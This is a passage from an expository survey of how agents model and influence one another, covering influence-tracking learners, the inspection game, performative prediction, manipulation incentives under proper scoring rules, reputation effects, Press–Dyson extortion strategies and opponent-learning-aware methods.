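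An agent that cares only about its payoff can use its influence without a special reward for doing so. Suppose A and the B of the running example each cooperate half the time, and A considers raising its chance of cooperating by 0.1 in one round. This lowers A's expected payoff in that round by 0.15 points, since A loses 2 points by cooperating if B cooperates and 1 if B defects. But B's chance of cooperating in the next round rises by 0.06, and B's cooperation is worth 3.5 points to A on average, so A can expect to gain 0.21 points. A learner that ignored B's response would account only for the loss and cooperate less.

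*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) automates this calculation for longer chains. In its game, players meet in pairs. One decides how much to give, and the other then passes on a rating that future partners will see. A player's generosity can therefore affect, through reputation, the behaviour of players who never saw it. The learning program fits a model of each other player's policy to public observations, then uses calculus to trace how a small change in its own behaviour would affect ratings, other players' responses and, eventually, its own reward. It reached 99% of the reward available under full cooperation. Several standard learning methods, which had to discover these effects by trial and error, ended up doing the same thing in every situation. The other players followed established rules, so the result shows that a program can learn to exploit a stable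 pattern of responses, but not what would happen if the other players were learning too.

### People who track their own influence

People seem to keep track of their influence as well. Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2008), in *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans*, studied this with the inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to check. Caltech, where they did the research, gave the payoffs in dollars:

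| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee works** | Employee 0.50, employer 0 | Employee 0, employer 1.00 |
| **Employee shirks** | Employee 0, employer 0.25 | Employee 0.50, employer 0 |

The employee wants to work only if the employer will inspect, and the employer wants to inspect only if the employee will shirk. In equilibrium, the employee works a fifth of the time and the employer inspects half the time. But an employee who works several times in a row may lead the employer to stop inspecting, and can then shirk safely.

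Hampton and colleagues compared three accounts of how people learn in this game. A player who uses simple reinforcement learning repeats whatever has paid well. A player who uses fictitious play predicts the opponent from the opponent's past moves. A player who follows the influence rule does the same but also allows for the effect of its own last move on the opponent. For an employee who estimates the probability of inspection as $p_t$, a simplified version of the influence rule is

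$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(I_t - p_t) - \kappa\,(W_t - w_t).$$

Here $I_t$ is 1 if the employer inspected and 0 if not, and $W_t$ is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if not. The term $w_t$ is the employee's estimate of the probability the employer assigned to the employee working. The weights $\eta$ and $\kappa$ are positive, and setting $\kappa = 0$ reduces the rule to a form of fictitious play with discounting.

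Suppose $p_t = 0.5$, $w_t = 0.2$, $\eta = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, and the employer didn't inspect. Fictitious play lowers the employee's estimate of the chance of inspection to 0.40 whether the employee worked or not. Under the influence rule, the estimate falls to 0.32 if the employee worked, because the employer will now expect more work and see less need to check. If the employee shirked, it falls only to 0.42. The employee is in effect using a simple model of how the employer responds to the employee's actions.

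The influence rule described people's choices better than the other two. Hampton and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, varied with the reward that players expected given their influence. Activity in part of the superior temporal sulcus, at the side of the brain, varied with the difference between their expected and actual influence.

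Whether people play this way appears to depend on the opponent. *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction* (Ogawa and Kameda, 2019) reports an experiment in which people made similar choices against a human and against a program that learned. They chose very differently against a program that acted with fixed probabilities they could not influence.

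Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026), in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, repeated the inspection game with 33 people who had damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, 16 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 73 with no brain damage. All played 150 rounds as the employee. They believed the employer was another person, but it was a program that responded to their choices. Across all three groups, people whose choices showed more use of the influence rule earned more, with a correlation of 0.52. The researchers had designed the program to reward this rule, so the result doesn't show how much tracking one's influence would earn against a human employer.

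The people with medial prefrontal damage earned as much as the others and used the influence rule to a similar degree, though they took longer to choose. So the activity that Hampton and colleagues saw there doesn't show that people need the region to track their influence, although other regions may have taken over after the injury.

The influence rule again fitted the choices best, but narrowly. On a standard score that penalises complexity, where lower is better, it averaged 306.3 per person, against 307.4 for reinforcement learning and 308.4 for fictitious play. Differences that small are weak evidence of which rule any one person was using. The evidence that people in general take some account of their influence is stronger than the evidence for this particular equation.

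### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A can also make a mistake by treating its own action as evidence about B. If A usually knows its partners well, an outsider who sees A cooperate may reasonably conclude that B is trustworthy. But A can't conclude this from its own move if it chose that move without knowing what B is like.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a sequence model can make this mistake. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it, and the model learns from records of the expert's choices. When the record shows the expert opening box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize. Now the model has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random and adds this choice to the record. The probability of a prize is one half, but the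 model again predicts one with certainty, because the opened box contained a prize in all its training data.

The same thing can happen with partners. Suppose that half of all partners cooperate with probability 0.8 after A cooperates, and the other half with probability 0.2 whatever A does. The training records come from experts who knew which kind they were facing and cooperated with 90% of the reciprocators and 10% of the others. A uses a sequence model trained on these records. It meets a new partner and happens to cooperate. If $\theta$ is the partner's type, the wrong and right ways to update after A's action $a$ and the partner's reply $b$ are

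$$\begin{aligned} \text{wrong:}&\quad P(\theta \mid a, b) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(b \mid \theta, a), \\ \text{right:}&\quad P(\theta \mid do(a), b) \propto P(\theta)\, P(b \mid \theta, a). \end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that A must still divide by the total over all types. The wrong formula has an extra term, $P(a \mid \theta)$, which is the probability that an expert would take A's action with that type of partner. Because of this term, A's own cooperation raises the probability that the partner reciprocates from 0.5 to 0.9 before the partner has done anything. If the partner then defects, the wrong formula gives a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.20 from the right one.

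The error can grow. Each time A cooperates and the partner defects, the odds that the partner reciprocates should fall to a quarter of what they were. With the extra term, they rise to 2.25 times what they were. After five such rounds in a row, A would be 98% sure that the partner reciprocates, when the correct probability is about 0.1%. A's growing confidence would also make it more likely to cooperate again.

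A modeller that uses the earlier formula for updating over types avoids this mistake, because that formula multiplies only the probabilities of B's moves. A's moves still belong in the history, since A can't interpret B's reply without knowing what B was replying to. A risks the mistake when it uses a single model to predict both players' moves and that model was trained on experts who knew more than A does. If A can see everything the experts saw, its action adds no false information, and both formulas give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues also show that training can teach a network to treat its own actions as interventions. The trainer lets the network act, then trains it on what the expert would have done at that point.

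The right update also depends on whether the agent acts before or after the thing it is predicting is settled. If the prize is already in a box, opening a box can't move it. But Ortega and colleagues note that if the choice came first and determined where the prize went, the chooser would be right to infer the prize's location from its choice. Similarly, if B decides whether to reciprocate only after seeing A's opening move, A can use that move to predict what kind of partner B will become.

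## When the modelled agent learns the prediction

In the loop described so far, A kept its prediction hidden, and B reacted only to what A did. But B may learn the prediction before acting, because A announces it, somebody leaks it, or B works it out. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the example of an insurance agent who looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover the car. The driver can infer that the agent expects another accident, and may then drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

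Suppose A announces that B will do a certain thing with probability $p$. The reaction function $f(p)$ is the true probability that B does it once A has announced $p$:

$$f(p) = P(\text{B does it} \mid do(\text{A announces } p)).$$

A can't infer $f$ from a record of old announcements and results alone, just as an observer couldn't measure the effect of A's verdicts by comparing past rounds. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) likewise treats the release of a prediction tool as an intervention and compares it with not releasing the tool.

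Say that A tells B how likely B is to miss a deadline. A warning makes B work harder, so $f$ slopes downwards:

$$f(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p.$$

If A announces that there is no risk, B relaxes and misses the deadline 80% of the time. If A announces that B is certain to miss it, B misses it only 30% of the time. A prediction is self-consistent if it equals the probability that results from announcing it. Here that means $p = 0.8 - 0.5p$, so $p = 0.8/1.5$, or about 0.533.

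### Why a self-consistent prediction usually exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, describes two replies from 1954, a paper by Herbert Simon and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*. Both papers used fixed-point theorems from topology to prove that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be correct.

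The proof for a single probability uses $g(p) = f(p) - p$, the amount by which the true probability exceeds the announced one. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, $g$ can't be negative at $p = 0$ or positive at $p = 1$. If $f$ is continuous, so is $g$, which must therefore equal zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1, and announcing that $p$ gives a correct prediction. This holds however B responds to announcements, even if it tries to defy them, provided that its behaviour never jumps in response to a tiny change in the announcement. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves the same result for predictions over several outcomes.

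Simon applied the argument to election forecasts. Some voters switch to the expected winner and others to the underdog, but a pollster could still publish a forecast that comes true. One difficulty is that people cast whole votes, so the result can't vary continuously. This matters little if voters change sides one at a time as the published figure rises, because some forecast will then be right to within one vote.

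Later economists disagreed about how widely the result applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. But Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version.

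There can also be several self-consistent predictions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, which makes one more likely. With the reaction function

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9),$$

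the newspaper would be right to announce 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The bank would much prefer 0.1.

### Repeated correction

The existence proof doesn't help A find the right number unless A knows $f$. An obvious method is to announce a probability, see how often B acts over many similar occasions, and announce that frequency next time. The table shows this method applied to the deadline example and to a B that reacts more strongly, with $f(p) = 1.25 - 1.5p$, cut off at 0 and 1.

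| Announcement | Mild reaction, $0.8 - 0.5p$ | Strong reaction, $1.25 - 1.5p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.163 |
| 5 | 0.538 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.534 | 1 |

Each correction multiplies the distance from the self-consistent prediction by the slope of $f$. With a slope of −0.5, the distance halves and changes sign each time, so the announcements approach 0.533. With a slope of −1.5, the distance changes sign and grows by half each time until the announcements reach the limits of 0 and 1. A then alternates between announcing that B is certain to miss the deadline, in which case B always meets it, and announcing that there is no risk, in which case B always misses it.

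The strong reaction also has a self-consistent prediction, at 0.5, but A overshoots it by correcting too much at once. If A moved only halfway towards the latest frequency each time, its announcements would run 0.600, 0.475, 0.506, 0.498 and settle at 0.5.

In the bank example, the self-consistent predictions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the slope of $f$ at these points is 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 respectively. Repeated correction therefore moves the prediction away from 0.6 and towards 0.1 or 0.9. A newspaper that starts by announcing 0.55 ends up announcing 0.1, and one that starts at 0.65 ends up at 0.9.

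### The contrarian

Suppose that B always does the opposite of what A announces. B could be a simple machine. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light, which flashes red if someone feeds it the prediction "green" and green if the prediction is "red". Building one takes only a few lines of code. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) expresses A's problem as an equation. A wants its prediction $P$ to match the box's action, but the action is always not-$P$, so A has to solve $P = \text{not-}P$, which has no solution however much knowledge or computing power A has.

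Announcing a probability doesn't help either. Let $p$ be the announced probability of green, and suppose that the box flashes red if $p$ is above one half and green otherwise. Then the actual probability of green, $f(p)$, is 1 when $p$ is at most one half and 0 when it is higher. It jumps from above $p$ to below $p$ without ever equalling it. The 1954 proof doesn't apply here because $f$ isn't continuous.

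If the box tossed a fair coin whenever $p$ was exactly one half, A could announce 0.5 and be right. Without that coin toss, A can randomise its own announcements, saying 0.50 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The box then flashes green in half of all rounds, which is close to A's average announcement. Someone who checks only how often green follows an announcement of "about a half" will find nothing wrong. But green always follows 0.50 and red always follows 0.51, so the individual announcements are as misleading as before.

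Scriven was interested in a contrarian who has to work out the prediction without hearing it. Such a B could choose at random among $n$ options, which would limit A to one chance in $n$ of guessing right. B does better by repeating A's reasoning and then choosing something else. Scriven's proof assumes that B cares more about surprising A than about anything else at stake, knows all the information that A is using, and has time to work out what follows from it. If this information implied that B would choose a particular option, B would realise this and choose another. A's information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none.

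Scriven thought that B could defeat statistical predictions just as easily. If A predicts that B will choose from some set of options $r$% of the time, B can do so $(100 - r)$% of the time. But this rule makes the prediction true when $r = 50$. Every continuous rule makes some prediction true, so B needs a discontinuous rule, like the box's, to falsify them all.

Scriven concluded from his theorem that determinism can't mean that every choice is predictable in principle. He took determinism to mean that every choice has a cause we could identify afterwards.

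In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) pointed out that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes that both the predictor, A, and the contrarian, B, can finish their calculations. They saw no reason to think so. To predict B, A has to allow for B's calculations, and to escape, B has to repeat A's, so the more either calculates, the more the other needs to. If A finishes and B runs out of time, B can't dodge and A's prediction is right. If A runs out of time, it can only guess. For every predictor there may be some contrarian that it can't predict, but it doesn't follow that a single contrarian can escape every predictor.

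This is a good objection to Scriven's version, but it doesn't help A against the box. Rummens and Cuypers have A write down its prediction at a set time and show it to B before B acts, so B has nothing to calculate and there is no race. They conclude that an observer outside a deterministic universe may be able to predict it fully even if nothing inside it can.

Ismael explains why determinism doesn't guarantee that a perfect predictor can exist inside the world. The laws determine what happens next only given the total state of the world, and no part of the world can establish that it has observed everything. However many facts A collects, the laws allow for some further influence that A hasn't seen. In special relativity, such an influence can always arrive from a region whose light had not yet reached A when A made its prediction.

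That is a real limit on A's knowledge, but it doesn't seem to be what defeats A here. A can know all it needs to about a box on a table and still be unable to announce a correct prediction. Rummens and Cuypers themselves point out that if A announces "green" by default whenever it can't find a consistent answer, everyone, including A, knows that the box will flash red. A could write "red" in a private notebook and be right, as long as the box had no access to what A wrote. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further, denying that the paradox has any implications for determinism or for the predictability of deterministic systems. At the least, the contrarian shows that A can know something without being able to announce it correctly, and this would be just as true in a world with some randomness.

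### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers took up the subject when Juan Perdomo and three co-authors published *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Their framework covers whole models as well as single announcements. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Once people start using the model, new data $z$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on it. A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on each case. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

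$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it brings about:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

Because $\theta$ appears twice in the performative risk, finding the optimum requires accounting for how each candidate model would change the data, but a stable model is found by comparing candidates with the data held fixed. When the prediction is a single announced probability and the loss is squared error, the stable predictions are exactly the self-consistent ones.

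Repeated correction becomes repeated retraining, in which A fits each new model to the data that the last one produced. It converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least $\gamma$, and smooth, meaning its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the data or the parameters change. Retraining converges if people react weakly enough to the model compared with how steeply the loss rises away from the best model. In the deadline example with squared error, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute slope of $f$. The mild reaction meets the condition because its $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, while the strong reaction fails it with an $\varepsilon$ of 1.5.

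People usually react to a model's predictions, not to its parameters, and two sets of parameters can give the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore redefines the framework so that the data depend on the predictions.

Many real reactions involve a jump. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold. The extra help stops abruptly at that threshold, so no slope, however steep, describes the reaction. His 2025 paper proves that if A may randomise, it can still learn to make calibrated predictions, meaning that outcomes match the announced probabilities on average.

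One such method works like this when A has no information that distinguishes one occasion from another:

1. For each possible announcement, A adds up its past errors, giving more weight to errors from similar announcements.
2. If announcements near 1 have been too low on balance, A announces 1. If those near 0 have been too high, A announces 0.
3. Otherwise, A searches for an announcement at which the weighted errors cancel out, and makes that one.
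4. After $n$ rounds A stops learning, and from then on it picks one of its $n$ past announcements at random each time.

The remaining error, averaged over tests that treat nearly equal announcements nearly alike, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, whatever the shape of $f$. As with the box, a test that sharply separated 0.50 from 0.51 could still expose A.

Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast can be a poor one. Suppose B's true probability is 0.01 above A's announcement when the announcement is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise, so no single announcement is self-consistent. A is calibrated if it mixes equally between 0.5 and a very slightly higher number, but its average squared error is then about 0.25, as bad as any announcement can produce here. If A announced 0 or 1 instead, B would be almost perfectly predictable and the average squared error would be 0.01. Miller,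 Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, had already warned that stable models can be far from optimal, and developed methods for reducing the performative risk directly.

### Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy

So if A wants the lowest squared error, it may have a reason to steer B. The same is true of a forecaster whose pay depends on accuracy. A scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives a forecaster points according to the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief always gives a better expected score than any other report. But this guarantee assumes that the forecast can't affect the outcome. McCarthy stated the assumption in 1956, and according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules still makes it.

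In the deadline example, A's expected squared error is

$$\big(p - f(p)\big)^2 + f(p)\big(1 - f(p)\big) = 2p^2 - 2.1p + 0.8,$$

which is lowest at $p = 2.1/4 = 0.525$. That announcement makes the true probability 0.5375, so the best-scoring report is wrong.

| Announcement | True probability | Squared inaccuracy | Randomness in B's behaviour | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5333 | 0.5333 | 0 | 0.24889 | 0.24889 |
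| 0.5250 | 0.5375 | 0.00016 | 0.24859 | 0.24875 |

When A understates the risk, B becomes a little more likely to miss the deadline. This moves B's chance of missing it away from 50% and makes B slightly easier to predict, which benefits A more than the lost accuracy hurts it.

The distortion is tiny here because the self-consistent prediction is already close to one half. Wherever the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

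$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $f'(p)$ is the slope of $f$. The error therefore grows with B's responsiveness and with the distance from one half. Suppose that B tends to do what A announces, with $f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p$. The self-consistent prediction is 0.7, but the best-scoring report is 0.85, which makes the true probability 0.745. A overstates it by more than 10 percentage points.

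In the bank example, the newspaper gets its best expected score under squared error by announcing that a run is certain. This announcement makes the probability of a run 0.946, so its expected squared error is 0.054. Announcing 0.1, which is safe and self-consistent, gives a higher expected error of 0.09.

No other proper scoring rule removes the problem entirely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there is a reaction function with only one self-consistent prediction, but some other report scores better than that prediction, even though the reaction is mild enough for repeated correction to converge. If one draws the reaction function at random from a suitably smooth distribution, a best-scoring report strictly between the extremes has zero probability of being self-consistent. The formula above gives the intuition, since its two sides can both be zero only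 if the slope is exactly zero or $p$ is exactly one half.

They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score. In 948 randomly generated cases, the average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring report and the probabilities it produced was 0.10. These were toy cases with linear reactions, so they show that large errors are possible but not how common such errors are in practice.

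Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that brings the best report as close to self-consistent as they like when there are only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the forecast can affect them. But the penalty for a given error then has to vary enormously from one probability to another. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that don't reward manipulation, but it does so within a particular two-outcome model that also allows for audits.

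Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a more general remedy, in which the forecaster treats the outcome probabilities as fixed while it looks for the best report, then observes the new probabilities and repeats. Because its search ignores any gain in score from influencing B, it has no incentive to steer B. If the process settles under a strictly proper scoring rule, it settles on a self-consistent prediction. The forecaster can move all the way to the best report in each round or take smaller steps by gradient descent. Oesterheld and colleagues obtain similar results for learners that minimise a version of regret that holds the outcomes fixed, and for prediction markets in which each trader is too small to move the price much.

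These methods reach different self-consistent predictions depending on where they start, not on which prediction is better, so the newspaper would still need a reason other than accuracy to start below 0.6.

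## When the modelled agent steers the model

In the cases so far, B reacted to predictions that A had already made. If B knows how A makes its predictions, it can act earlier, choosing today's move partly for its effect on tomorrow's prediction. Let $M(b)$ be the model A will have after seeing B do $b$, and let $V(M)$ be what B can expect to earn from the next round onward against an A with model $M$. B then chooses the move with the highest value of

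$$u_B(b) + \delta\, V(M(b)).$$

The first term is B's expected payoff in this round. The discount factor $\delta$ described A's memory earlier, but from here on it is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the current one. B has no reason to steer if it doesn't care about later rounds, if A doesn't act on its model, or if B's choice of move doesn't affect that model.

### Beating a known predictor

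In an earlier example, A won every round of matching pennies because it knew that B was using fictitious play. If A uses fictitious play instead, B can keep the same count as A and show whichever side A doesn't expect, so A loses 1 in every round. A still estimates the frequency of heads accurately. If A starts with half a count for heads, then after 100 rounds it gives heads a probability of 0.5025, and B has shown heads exactly half the time.

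Discounting old rounds wouldn't help A, because B can do the same calculation with discounted counts. Keeping the starting counts secret would only delay B, who could work them out by watching when A switches sides.

B loses nothing by steering A here, because the move that misleads A also wins the round. In other games B has to accept a loss first. An opponent that knew how Adaptive Pavlov classified policies could have imitated whichever policy drew the most useful reply for the first six rounds, even if the imitation lost points.

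### Building a reputation

Economists have studied this kind of investment since the late 1970s, starting with a puzzle about a chain store. The store faces a long series of possible competitors, one at a time. It can fight each one that enters its market, at a loss to both, or accommodate it. Reasoning backward from the last competitor implies that the store will accommodate every one. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, asks what competitor 101 should do if the store has fought the first 100, since the theory's prediction would then have been wrong 100 times in a row.

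Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts proposed an answer in 1982. Suppose the store has a small probability of being a tough type that always fights. An ordinary store then gains by fighting early, because later competitors will take it for the tough type. Competitors stay out until the last few periods, and the number of those periods doesn't depend on the length of the series. The same idea helps explain why people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. If each player has even a small probability of being committed to tit-for-tat, both cooperate until near the end.

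This answer depends on which committed type the theorist adds. Adding a small chance that the store always accommodates would change nothing. A theorist who can choose any type can justify a wide range of outcomes. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) found a result that holds whatever other types are possible.

A game between a firm and its customers shows how it works. The firm is B, and the customers take turns as A.

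| | Customer buys the expensive product | Customer buys the cheap product |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes a high effort** | Firm 2, customer 3 | Firm 0, customer 2 |
| **Firm makes a low effort** | Firm 3, customer 0 | Firm 1, customer 1 |

In a single round, the firm does better with low effort whatever the customer buys, so the customer buys the cheap product and each gets 1. The firm would get 2 if it could commit to high effort. A customer prefers the expensive product when the probability of high effort is above one half.

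The theorem assumes that the firm stays in business indefinitely, while each customer buys once and chooses a best response to the effort they expect. Customers see the firm's whole record. Before the first sale, they assign a positive probability $\mu_0$ to the firm being a committed type that always makes a high effort. An ordinary firm instead maximises its own discounted payoff.

Suppose the firm makes a high effort in every round. Let $\mu_t$ be the customers' probability for the committed type before round $t$, and let $P_t$ be the probability they give to high effort in that round, counting both types. The committed type predicts high effort with certainty, so by Bayes' rule

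$$\mu_{t+1} = \frac{\mu_t}{P_t}.$$

Whenever $P_t$ is at or below some level $q$, high effort multiplies $\mu$ by at least $1/q$. Since $\mu$ can't exceed 1, the number of such rounds is at most

$$K = \frac{\ln \mu_0}{\ln q}.$$

With a prior of 0.01 and $q = 0.5$, $K$ is 6.6. Each round in which customers doubt the firm at least doubles the probability of the committed type, from 1% to at least 2%, then 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. A seventh doubling would take it above 100%, so the firm fails to get the response it wants in at most six rounds, which needn't be consecutive.

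Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, turns this into a lower bound on the firm's payoff. In the worst case, the six bad rounds come first, and the firm gets 0 in each of them and 2 in every later round. Its average discounted payoff is $2\delta^6$, which is 1.88 if $\delta = 0.99$ but 1.06 if $\delta = 0.9$. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the bound approaches 2. The firm can secure this payoff by always making a high effort, so it gets at least that much in every equilibrium, including those in which it does something else.

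More sceptical customers learn faster. If they thought that only a committed firm would ever make a high effort, one round of it would make them certain that the firm was committed. Wolitzky points out that customers only need to expect high effort, not conclude that the firm is committed, and they may expect it from an ordinary firm protecting its reputation.

### Where reputation fails

The more the customers doubt the firm at first, the more patient it has to be, but the number of rounds that can go badly grows slowly as the prior falls. With a prior of one in a million, at most 19 rounds can go badly, and a firm with $\delta = 0.99$ still secures a payoff of 1.65.

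Customers must also be able to see what the firm would do. In the chain-store game, a competitor that stays out never learns whether the store would have fought. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result must be modified when the players don't move at the same time, because different policies can then look the same.

It also matters that each customer buys only once. A long-lived A may worry that B will behave well only until A responds as B wishes, and will then punish A. No run of good behaviour before that point can rule this out, and the same difficulty arises with A's untested responses to tit-for-tat. According to *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, the possibility that B is committed to a strategy still guarantees B some payoff against a long-lived opponent, but generally a lower one. If the players are equally patient and both are building reputations, even shared interests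 may not help. Wolitzky describes a game in which both players get 1 if both choose a certain action and 0 otherwise. Even though each might be committed to that action, in some equilibria both players' average payoffs are close to 0.

If customers see only an imperfect sign of effort, such as a review, the firm can still secure roughly its commitment payoff, but under fairly general conditions its reputation doesn't last. Once customers are nearly sure of high effort, one bad review hardly changes their minds, so the firm gains by slacking now and then. These lapses may be rare, but they continue, so customers eventually learn that the firm isn't committed. Economists have built models in which reputations last by assuming that the firm's type occasionally changes or that customers remember only recent rounds.

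Noisy evidence also makes reputation sensitive to small mistakes by the modeller. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, considers customers who hold a committed firm to slightly too high a standard. Say that high effort produces a good review 80% of the time and low effort 40%. If customers knew the firm was the ordinary type, it could average at most

$$2 - \frac{1 - 0.8}{0.8 - 0.4} = 1.5.$$

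If customers had correct beliefs about the committed type, reputation would raise a very patient firm's payoff to nearly 2. Vong proves that if they instead think a committed firm gets good reviews 81% of the time, a patient firm can average no more than 1.5, the same limit as when no one thinks it might be committed.

No mixture of high and low effort produces 81% good reviews, so the ordinary firm can't imitate what customers are looking for. Even if it always makes a high effort and customers expect this, its 80% good reviews fit the ordinary type slightly better than the committed one. The difference is only about 0.0003 nats per review, so it takes about 7,000 reviews for the odds on commitment to fall tenfold. The result therefore applies to extremely patient firms, and is less informative about how a one-point error would affect a business with a few hundred customers.

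The effect survives if the ordinary firm can produce the evidence that customers expect. If the committed type makes a high effort 75% of the time, it gets 70% good reviews. If customers expect 71% instead, that matches a firm that makes a high effort 77.5% of the time, and the ordinary firm can build a reputation for that level of effort.

### Extortion

In a reputation game, B benefits from A's uncertainty about its type. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, B can also profit from an A that models it perfectly. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of policies that fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. With the payoffs used earlier, one of them enforces

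$$s_B - 1 = 3\,(s_A - 1),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the long-run averages and 1 is what each player gets when both defect. B's gain over mutual defection is always three times A's.

B needs to remember only the previous round:

| Previous round | Probability that B cooperates next | Change from B's previous move | $(\text{B's payoff} - 1) - 3(\text{A's payoff} - 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
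| B cooperated, A defected | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| B defected, A cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column gives the change from B's last move to its chance of cooperating next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because B's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall for ever. Every entry in the last column is 26 times the entry beside it, so the last column also averages zero, which is the relation above. Press and Dyson prove the general result by making a determinant equal zero, which is why the policies are called zero-determinant strategies. They also show that A can't avoid the relation by using a longer memory.

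If A always defects, both players end up with 1. If A always cooperates, B cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so A averages 1.91 and B averages 3.73. A's payoff can rise only if B's rises three times as much, and both are highest when A always cooperates. If A treats B's policy as fixed and learns it correctly, A will therefore cooperate every time, and a more accurate model only leads it to give in sooner.

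Press and Dyson simulated an A that didn't model B at all and made small changes that raised its own payoff. B enforced a factor of 5. In all ten runs they plotted, A ended up giving B the maximum, 3.94, and getting 1.59 itself. They didn't prove that this always happens. B also has reason to limit the factor, because A's reward for cooperating approaches zero as the factor grows. With a factor of 1 the split is fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the policies that enforce it.

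A can refuse by always defecting, which lowers its own score by 0.91 points a round and B's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if B is still watching A's play and might change its policy. If B has set its policy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", A just loses points.

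Experiments with people are broadly consistent with this. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, cite studies in which people often refused to give in, so that extortionate programs outscored them but lost a great deal in doing so. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion did better than a generous policy when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players eventually averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. Those players were programs, and people may have given in because punishing a program that can't respond is pointless.

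### Steering a learner

A program can also learn to steer another program that is itself learning. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually shortened to LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy in the direction that would most improve its payoff if the other agent stayed the same. A LOLA learner instead adjusts its policy to improve the payoff it would get after the other agent's next learning step.

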